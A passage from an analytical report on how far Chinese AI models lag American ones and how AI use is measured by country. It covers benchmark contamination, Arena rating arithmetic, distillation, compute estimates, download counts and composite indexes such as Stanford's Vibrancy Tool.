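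Contamination may also have raised V4 Pro's scores on the public tests. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, which may let the model recall answers instead of working them out. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a known test without copying its questions. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench are not public, and V4 Pro did badly on both. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

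But contamination cannot be the whole explanation. The widest gap is on the hacking challenges, which CAISI took from a university's training platform. The easier tests would hide a gap even if nobody had cheated, since a model that scores 100 per cent cannot score any higher. Some popular tests are also badly made. Stanford HAI cites a review that found that 42 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid.

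Outsiders cannot check private tests such as PortBench, which CAISI has not published. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges from a subset of the tasks.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lag was longer for longer tasks. On 70 short exercises, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute did not use special methods to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

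### Kimi K3 and later Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 renewed the argument over whether China had caught up. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted 19 on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none of the 35 covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) partly filled that gap. Evaluators asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

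K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. For a company with weak defences, that success matters more than its average result, because an attacker can keep trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to poorly protected systems.

By scaling01's estimates, K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but four to five months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index by weight, and coding is one of K3's strengths. The joint assessment did not give a lag in months.

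The gap seems to have widened since. On 8 December 2026, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was four points in January, but Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks, so the January and December gaps are not directly comparable. Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the top American score rose by seven and the top Chinese score by one. Both of those dates appear to fall after the change of weights, and if they do, the change does not explain the increase. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November of a lag of up to nine months.

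None of these lags accounts for price. In spring 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In December, according to Huxiu, the Chinese model GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, five times as much as OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol.

### The gap of 2.7 per cent

Stanford HAI concluded in its 2026 report that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead. That is hard to reconcile with a lag of several months.

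| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Users' votes on Arena | 39 points, or "2.7%" |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 4 months (6 on a strict count) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
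| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the frontier, on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The 2.7 per cent comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. In such a system, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. It gives the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win, with a tie counting as half a win:

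1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Claude should therefore win about 56 per cent of its contests with the Chinese model. That is a small but real advantage.

Stanford HAI divided the 39-point gap by 1,464 to get 2.7 per cent. This percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the models would have ratings of 503 and 464. Claude would still win 56 per cent of the time, but the gap would be 8.4 per cent.

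Such percentages still circulate widely. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had narrowed to around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record", but Stanford HAI's own series showed a smaller gap, 0.4 per cent, in February 2025.

Even without the percentage, Arena shows a close race, but the Chinese model could still be several months behind. Most people ask questions that both models can answer, so many votes depend on tone and presentation. Even American companies are hard to tell apart on Arena, where OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's and 17 ahead of the Chinese one. CAISI also scores models in points, and a 400-point lead again means tenfold odds, but of solving a task rather than winning a vote. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so it would solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro had an even chance of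 solving it.

Arena ratings also have a problem similar to contamination. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can privately test several versions of a model before one appears in the public ranking, and that training on Arena-style data raises scores on similar tests. CAISI's tests are the better guide for export officials, who care more about a model's ability to hack or design weapons than about how pleasant its writing is.

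### Models that developers hold back

The lags above are between released models, but Epoch AI warns that leading American developers do not always release their strongest ones. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for selected partners on 7 April 2026, but its employees could use it from 24 February. The model has no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimates one of about 161, a level that no publicly released model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. By that estimate, the real frontier was about two months ahead of the public one.

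This hardly changes Kimi K3's lag, however, because a backward-looking lag depends on when the leader passed the follower's level. Counting Mythos Preview from February would move that date from 5 March to 24 February and increase the lag from 4.4 months to 4.7. Models held back have much more effect on forecasts of when China will catch up, because they raise the level China has to reach.

Chinese developers presumably also finish their models some time before release, so only the difference between the two countries' delays biases the lag. scaling01 suggests that longer safety testing in the United States could add about a month. CAISI may know more about these delays, since it is the US government's main contact for companies that want their models tested.

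### How much is distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model by training on its answers or by having it grade a weaker model's work. The developer then gets some of the benefit of the research and compute that went into the stronger model, for the price of the queries.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, often on their own models, but the American complaint is about using a competitor's model against its terms of service. Reuters' sources disagree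 on how much distillation helps. An American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and speculatively estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. The two models score nearly the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although Grok 4 used an estimated 120 times as much compute and came out only four months earlier. Ordinary progress in algorithms could not explain such a large difference in four months. Distillation could explain part of it, as could wasteful training at xAI, clever engineering at Moonshot, or an error in the estimate for Grok 4.

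The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safeguards block many hacking requests, so a model trained on the answers of Anthropic's models would learn little about hacking. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had focused on other skills.

A sudden acceleration is not conclusive evidence of distillation either. scaling01 found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could heavy tuning to well-known tests or the general rule that following is easier than leading. American developers have better evidence in their query logs, which record who asked for what, but they cannot tell from the logs how much the answers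 improved a Chinese model.

### What a release proves

A model's origin hardly matters when assessing the risk of misuse. Kimi K3 can break into a weakly defended network whether or not Moonshot distilled it from another model, and it can't be withdrawn now that anyone can download its weights.

A release is much weaker evidence of what a country could do alone. It shows that a company based there had the staff, data and chips it needed at the time, wherever these came from. The chips could have been almost anywhere. A well-run training job gets about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second out of an H100, so 2,000 of them could have trained Kimi K2 Thinking in two months:

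4.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.3 million seconds ≈ 61 days

That is about a thousandth of the compute thought to be in China at the end of 2025. Earlier experiments would have taken more, but Moonshot could have bought 2,000 chips legally, obtained them from a smuggled shipment or rented them in a Malaysian data center, and the finished model would be the same.

Pangu Ultra is more informative, because Huawei reported training it on its own Ascend chips. This is evidence that a Chinese company can complete a training run of over 10²⁵ FLOP without Nvidia chips, but not that China can do so without foreign suppliers, since Huawei's chips have relied on processor dies from TSMC and imported memory.

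The best test of a country's own ability would be to cut off outside help and see whether its models keep improving. The United States may be starting such a test by tightening its chip controls, while American developers try to stop distillation. The best Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by only one point in the month or so before 8 December, as one would expect if these measures were working. But a month is less than the usual time between two releases from the same developer, and one strong Chinese model could reverse the trend. The gap between the two countries also widened mostly because the top American score rose by seven points, which Chinese developers' loss of access cannot explain.

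## Downloads and usage by country

A country that trains no frontier models can still rent one or download an open-weight one. Leading in development also may not lead to wide use. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that the United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranked 21st for adoption in early 2026.

Trackers therefore measure use separately from development. Developers' logs show roughly where their customers are. Microsoft also has telemetry, the automatic reports that devices send about which apps and websites people use. Survey researchers ask people directly, and sites that host open-weight models count downloads.

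### Counting users from device data

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft adjusts anonymised telemetry for population, internet access and the market shares of devices and operating systems. The next edition came out in September 2026 and covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The April to June figures below come from Al Bayan's newspaper report on that edition, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

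| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Saudi Arabia climbed the most places in the latest edition, from 30th to 25th, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Thailand's share grew by more than a third between early 2025 and early 2026, but at 13.4 per cent it is still below the world average.

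South Korea has gained more percentage points than any other country in the table. Microsoft attributes part of the growth in Asia to models that handle local languages better. It notes that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. The timing fits that explanation, but The Decoder lists other possible causes, including a new AI law and a national strategy committee. If language was the main cause, an American company's release increased South Korean adoption more than the five notable models South Korean developers made that year.

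Microsoft's measure counts how many people use AI regardless of how much they use it, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who works with one all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) points out that the measure also leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs. It therefore probably misses a lot of use at work.

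The estimates are weakest where Microsoft has little data. Microsoft lists Iran (up 31 per cent) and Russia (up 25 per cent) among the 15 economies where the user share grew fastest. Those two figures deserve little confidence, because Our World in Data warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Where Microsoft has no estimate for a country, it uses the regional average, so several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). If AI use doubled in one of these countries, its figure might barely change.

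### Calculating a per-person index

Anthropic's Economic Index counts how much people use the company's chatbot, Claude. To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic divides each one's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population:

usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

A country with 2 per cent of Claude use and 0.5 per cent of the people has an index of 4, meaning that it uses Claude four times as much as its population would suggest.

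Anthropic published the index values below in September 2025. Each value multiplied by the country's working-age population (rounded here) is proportional to that country's total use.

| Country | Usage index | Working-age population | Relative total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.27 | 980 million | 265 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 27 million | 78 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 190 million | 68 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 125 million | 25 |
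| Singapore | 4.6 | 4.2 million | 19 |

Of the five countries, Singapore used Claude the least in total but the most per working-age person, while India ranked first in total use and fourth per person. India's total use was nearly 14 times Singapore's, but the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude 17 times as much as one in India. Total use is the better measure of how many chips it takes to serve a country's users, and use per person is the better measure of how much its economy relies on Claude.

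Richer countries use Claude more per person. Anthropic found that 1 per cent more GDP per person goes with about 0.7 per cent more use. If that held across the whole range, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The United States accounted for 21.6 per cent of all use, with India second.

The order at the top is less stable. Israel came first per person in that data, followed by Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. Tarre (2026) reports in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that Australia was first by the June 2026 edition, with more than six times the use its population would suggest. A change in method may have contributed. Each earlier edition used a seven-day sample, which could coincide with a national holiday, whereas Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations every day.

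The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's table but was not in Anthropic's top five. Both results can be right, because most residents might use AI only lightly or prefer a chatbot other than Anthropic's.

OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person. It first published data by country in August 2026, in *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026), when it had more than a billion users. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), runs to September. Neither release includes company accounts or the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that such data understate use in workplaces and education.

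### Whether poorer countries are catching up

Microsoft reports a widening gap between the Global North and the Global South, while OpenAI reports that the gap is closing. Anthropic (2026) found in March that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of per-person use, up from 45 per cent.

Much of the disagreement between Microsoft and OpenAI comes from whether the gap between North and South is measured in percentage points or proportionally. In late 2025, 24.7 per cent of people in the North and 14.1 per cent in the South used AI. By spring 2026 the figures were 28.8 and 16.2. The gap grew from 10.6 points to 12.6, but the ratio hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.78. In the second quarter alone, usage rose by more points in the North but by a slightly larger percentage in the South (5.2 per cent against 4.7).

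OpenAI's evidence includes changes in rank, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rising the most. A rise in rank doesn't establish that a country is catching up, because it can overtake its neighbours while falling further behind the leaders. OpenAI also reports that messages per person grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere, which is better evidence of catching up, though only for one company's product.

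Internet access accounts for a good part of the gap. In early 2026, 90.1 per cent of people in the North were online, against 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing each region's AI users by its internet users gives:

North: 27.5 ÷ 90.1 ≈ 31%  South: 15.4 ÷ 65.7 ≈ 23%

The gap shrinks from 12 points to about seven. But Microsoft already uses internet access to adjust its estimates, so this calculation partly reverses an assumption instead of testing it.

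### Users who are missing or in the wrong place

A company's logs cover only its own customers. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports Microsoft's finding that DeepSeek was becoming more popular in Africa. If a million Kenyans switched from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, OpenAI's data would show Kenyan use falling even though Kenyans were using as much AI as before.

China is the extreme case because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots there. A map based on their logs would show almost no users in one of the world's largest AI markets. Chinese people mostly use Chinese services, whose logs outsiders cannot read.

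People in China who use American chatbots usually need a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. If the server is in Singapore, the logs may place them in Singapore. This error can especially distort the figures for small countries. If one in a thousand working-age people in China appeared to be in Singapore, that would add nearly a million people, equal to almost a quarter of Singapore's working-age population. The same number would hardly affect the American figure. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this traffic they detect, so Singapore's high position in Anthropic's index may be partly due to VPNs. But Singapore also ranks high in Microsoft's data, which come from devices, so VPNs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

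A survey of a country's whole population would avoid many of these problems. It could cover every company's products, as well as models that people run on their own computers. But people would have to remember their use and recognise it as AI, which is harder when the AI is part of a search engine or a word processor.

Surveys of a company's customers can show how keen users work, but not how many people in a country use AI. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of what they did with Claude. Only 12 per cent of these users were women, and roughly 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. Anthropic states that the sample does not represent the general population.

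### Whose open-weight models people download

Developers of open-weight models have no complete record of their users, so researchers use download counts from Hugging Face, an American site where most such models are available. Studies usually group these counts by the developer's country, which shows whose models people download but not which countries the models go to.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. It also looked at derivatives, new models that people make by training an existing one further. Chinese models were the basis for 10 per cent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026. The European Union's share fell from 58 per cent to 4 per cent.

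Use of Chinese models has grown even faster on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models. Their share of the text processed by open models there rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months, though this counts only programmers who had already chosen an open model. In the wider market, Chinese developers earn much less than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, partly because anyone can run a free Chinese model without paying its developer.

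China's share also depends on which models are counted. *The ATOM Report* covers language models, whereas *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers every type of model on Hugging Face, including image models. It puts China's share at 6.3 per cent in one period and 17.1 per cent in another, far below the share in the newer language-model data.

Researchers must also choose whether to assign a derivative model to the country of the original model or the country of the people who adapted it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analyses 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models, including 1,792 derivatives made by other people, and counts each derivative towards the country of the original model. If a hospital in Brazil adapted Alibaba's Qwen, its version would count as Chinese. This is reasonable for measuring Alibaba's influence, but it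 leaves out the Brazilian engineers' work.

Download totals are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. The increase in the year to March 2026 was 1.7 billion downloads, or 4.7 million a day, far more than the number of people who could plausibly be setting up models. Programs account for much of the increase, because a server may download a model again whenever it restarts. A test script that downloads a model 100 times a day adds 36,500 downloads a year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reduces this problem by using Hugging Face's internal records, which exclude duplicates and go back to June 2020.

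Download counts can also understate use, which is harder to correct than overstatement. A company can download a model once, copy it to a thousand servers and use it for years, and Hugging Face would record a single download. A model running on a private machine need not send usage data to anyone.

Scientific papers reveal a little of this hidden use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) searches papers for the names of models, much as Trišović and colleagues did for foundation models in general. This can find models that researchers ran entirely offline, and the researchers' addresses show where they work. But scientists may name only a model family that includes both open and closed versions, which the study labels "mixed" unless it has more specific evidence. Companies and armies also seldom publish papers about the models they use.

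### Getting the weights and running them at scale

Downloading a very large model is easy. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can download them in an hour and a half.

Running the model takes more hardware than downloading it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640, slightly too little to hold the weights. Two such servers would be enough, as would one with newer chips that have more memory. Many users rent instead. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and three other open-weight models through online services. One of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3, ran on the servers of Together AI, an American company.

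A couple of servers may be enough for a ministry or a criminal gang, but not for a whole country. Suppose that one H100 can generate 1,000 tokens a second, shared among all its users, and that ten million people each need 10,000 tokens a day. Spread evenly over the day's 86,400 seconds, that would take:

(10,000,000 × 10,000) ÷ (86,400 × 1,000) ≈ 1,160 chips

If the same people used agents that each needed a million tokens a day, the country would need about 116,000 chips, roughly as many as Huawei is thought to have at Horinger. Both figures would be higher if they accounted for busy hours.

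When a model's weights are released openly, it makes less sense to say that AI reached one country before another. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's weights made them available in Kenya, France and the United States at the same time. France's best model was about 13 months behind the frontier in April 2026, but French companies could now run Kimi K3, which was less than five months behind at its release. The 13-month lag still reflects how well French developers are doing, but it no longer reflects which models French users can get. How much users can do with the model still depends on how many chips they own or can rent.

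A country that rents chips abroad depends on whoever owns them, but a Kenyan company that loses access to one data centre can run the same weights at another. Anthropic's customers could not do the same when the company switched off Mythos and Fable for everyone in June 2026.

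## Where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

A country's rank depends heavily on which kind of evidence a tracker uses. The table compares the main figures for the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates (where AI use is very widespread) and Malaysia (a chip hub). Dashes mark missing figures.

| Evidence | United States | China | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | – | – |
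| Share of NeurIPS authors by employer, 2025 | 32% | 37% | – | – |
| Compute located there, sold since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | – | No share, but $11.3 billion of GPU imports in 16 months |
| Compute its companies own, end of 2025 | At least 71% | just over 5% | – | – |
| Best model | The frontier | 4.4 months behind (Kimi K3, July 2026) | None on the 2025 list of notable models | None on the 2025 list of notable models |
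| Working-age people using generative AI, spring 2026 | 33.0% | Patchy data | 73.3% | – |

The two right-hand columns are half empty, largely because trackers concentrate on the two leaders. Epoch AI's ownership data, for example, put every company outside the largest American and Chinese groups under "Other". Malaysia's position also depends heavily on the choice of row. Taipei Times (2025) says the country has many facilities that develop and run AI models, and that American companies such as Oracle are expanding there fast. Oracle's chips in Johor count towards Malaysia if chips are counted by location, but towards the United States if they are counted by ownership.

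China matches or leads the United States in papers and conference authors, but its models are months behind and it has between a seventh and a fourteenth as much compute. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, finds the same pattern, with chips well behind and models close. China's government gives its heaviest support to chips, so the pattern does not simply follow state spending.

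### A large gap in chips and a small one in models

A tenfold disadvantage in compute sounds as if it should leave a developer years behind. It need not, because the frontier moves so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the compute in the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed every nine months, as they did for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, the same compute goes about 2.5 times as far after a year. Taking the lower growth rate:

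4 × 2.5 = 10 times a year

A developer with the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute would then be about 12 months behind. The lag would be about 10 months with a sevenfold compute gap and about 14 months with a fourteenfold gap. These figures assume that the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does. Learning them six months later would add about two and a half months to the lag.

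Measured lags are shorter. China's has averaged seven months since 2023, which on this scale corresponds to a fourfold gap in compute, and Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, the other explanations therefore have to account for the remaining factor of roughly 2.5 to 4. A tenfold gap is realistic for individual companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

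A shortage of chips may have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it writes, and a form of trial-and-error training that takes less computing power. But it published both, so American developers can use them too. Epoch AI also argues that finding new methods takes many experiments, which favours developers with more chips, and that some methods help more in larger training runs.

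Copying a capability takes fewer resources than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Chinese developers also save work by sharing with one another. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) credits this openness with keeping them near the frontier despite their shortage of compute. People in the field told aiproem, the author of *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other Chinese developers close the remaining gap with further training. That would spare most of them the most expensive step. This advantage cannot be purely Chinese, though, because anyone can download the same base model.

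American developers gain much less from distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's answers, because they already have the stronger models. The benefit also varies with the task. DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) on answers from R1. It scored 84 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, but only 34 per cent on a four-choice science test, where R1 scored 72 and guessing would score about 25. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. That is about the factor needed, but the guess is too rough to count as confirmation.

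Test scores may also make the gap look smaller than it is. gleech compared models' results on an older test with those on a fresh one that was equally hard for people. Western models did 10 per cent worse on the fresh test, and Chinese models did 21 per cent worse. Chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in 11, so this is only suggestive. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie thinks the gap may be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models. If either point is right, there is less of a clash between the kinds of evidence to explain.

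Counting smuggled and rented chips raises China's share of the world's compute from about 5 per cent to 12.5 per cent, which makes the national gap much less surprising. The gap between Anthropic and the two Chinese companies remains about as surprising, because it is a gap in spending, which should already include what those companies pay to rent chips.

**Concentration.** National totals include much compute that frontier developers don't use. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, under a third of all the compute sold. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or recommends videos and advertisements. Excluding it would narrow the gap between the United States and China only if China devoted a larger share of its compute to frontier work, and there is little sign of that. ByteDance also uses compute to recommend videos,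 and dozens of developers compete for the remaining chips. China had about 1.86 million H100e in total, including smuggled chips, only slightly more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI used alone.

**Serving customers.** OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and its users. A Chinese developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute that put 80 per cent of it into research would have a smaller disadvantage there:

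10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 6

If the Chinese developer had no customers, the research gap would be fivefold, so this explanation accounts for at most a factor of two.

| Explanation | How far it could narrow the gap | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient methods | Little, if both sides learn them | Retraining a Chinese model from its published recipe |
| Distillation | Perhaps several-fold | Progress after American developers cut off access |
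| Uncounted chips | About 2.5 times, for national totals | Electricity use and cloud companies' customer records |
| Concentration | Unknown | Estimates of compute use for each Chinese developer |
| Serving customers | At most 2 times | Company accounts that separate research from inference |

At their upper limits, these explanations together would more than account for the short lag, so we cannot tell from the lag which of them is right. Epoch AI has used company accounts to run one small test. A follower that learns from the leader should need fewer experiments and be able to use a larger share of its research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this prediction and Zhipu does not, and calls the evidence inconclusive. Better disclosure would help, but Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds that developers seldom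 say which chips they trained on.

The slowdown in Chinese models in late 2026 is a poor natural experiment because the two causes Ahmed blames, export controls and a crackdown on distillation, came at about the same time. Comparing companies would be more informative. If the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation slowed down while Chinese rivals with similar chips did not, the crackdown would be the likelier cause.

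### What the trackers knew about DeepSeek

The indicators can be checked against DeepSeek's R1, which surprised almost everyone even though much of the evidence was public. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before American controls began in October 2022. It published its cheaper training method in February 2024 and its memory-saving design that May, in a model priced so low that Chinese competitors cut their prices. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that year that money had never been the problem, but chip bans were. AI Frontiers later quoted this remark. ChinaTalk translated the interview in November 2024, the month DeepSeek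 previewed its reasoning model. V3, the base model for R1, came out in late December.

Some people who read Chinese sources had therefore noticed. Most trackers had not, for two different reasons.

Some of the available evidence had not been collected. Nobody had published a study of DeepSeek's staff, although their names were on its papers and Zegart and Johnston needed only a public database to do one later. The number of chips was much harder to find out. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that estimates of the company's Nvidia chips still varied widely after R1's release. In March 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to chips for DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reports that the servers in the case had gone on to Malaysia and that Singapore's government did not know their final destination.

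Even perfect national statistics would not have revealed DeepSeek, because one small company barely changes a country's share of papers or conference authors. A November 2024 Stanford report on national AI strength used Baidu's Ernie 4.0 as its example of a Chinese language model, and its figures stopped at 2023.

People also overlooked other available signals. V3's weights were public for more than three weeks before R1 appeared on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Framework, a plan to ration advanced chips around the world, on 13 January. The plan had been in preparation for months, so its timing is weak evidence of whether officials had read the V3 paper. The delay among investors is harder to explain, since share prices did not fall until a full week after R1's release.

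The signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. In mid-2024, a watchlist of Chinese companies with good papers and thousands of chips would have included DeepSeek, but also Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and several others. It would have correctly pointed to China but given little help in choosing the company. Judging whether such signals are useful would require counting the companies that showed them and then produced nothing remarkable, and nobody seems to have done so.

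Kimi K3 caused a similar surprise in July 2026, although trackers had far better data by then. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lag of six to 12 months, and cites CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. People were surprised because they had followed DeepSeek rather than Moonshot, the company behind K3. Epoch AI's index already showed that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, was only five months behind at its release in April, so K3's lag of 4.4 months was only a slight narrowing of the American lead.

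### One score for a whole country

Composite indexes combine many indicators into a single score. The best known for AI is Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe how it ranks 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight groups, or pillars, such as research, economy and infrastructure. The tool first puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

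score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

In 2023 private investors put $67.2 billion into AI in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. If the lowest country had none, the United States scores 100 and China about 12. The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, then of the pillars. Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median for each weight unless users change it.

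Weights can decide which of two countries comes first. Suppose that country A scores 80 for research and 20 for infrastructure, while country B scores 40 and 50. With equal weights A is ahead:

A: (5 × 80 + 5 × 20) ÷ 10 = 50  B: (5 × 40 + 5 × 50) ÷ 10 = 45

With a weight of 4 for research and 6 for infrastructure, B is ahead:

A: (4 × 80 + 6 × 20) ÷ 10 = 44  B: (4 × 40 + 6 × 50) ÷ 10 = 46

Neither country has changed, and a reasonable person could defend either set of weights.

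Small changes like this make no difference at the top of the real ranking. The 2025 edition gives the United States 78.60 points, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Small changes can matter a great deal further down, where the countries from fourth to tenth are all within 1.7 points of each other, according to Aigazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*. The United Arab Emirates leads Japan by 0.02 points.

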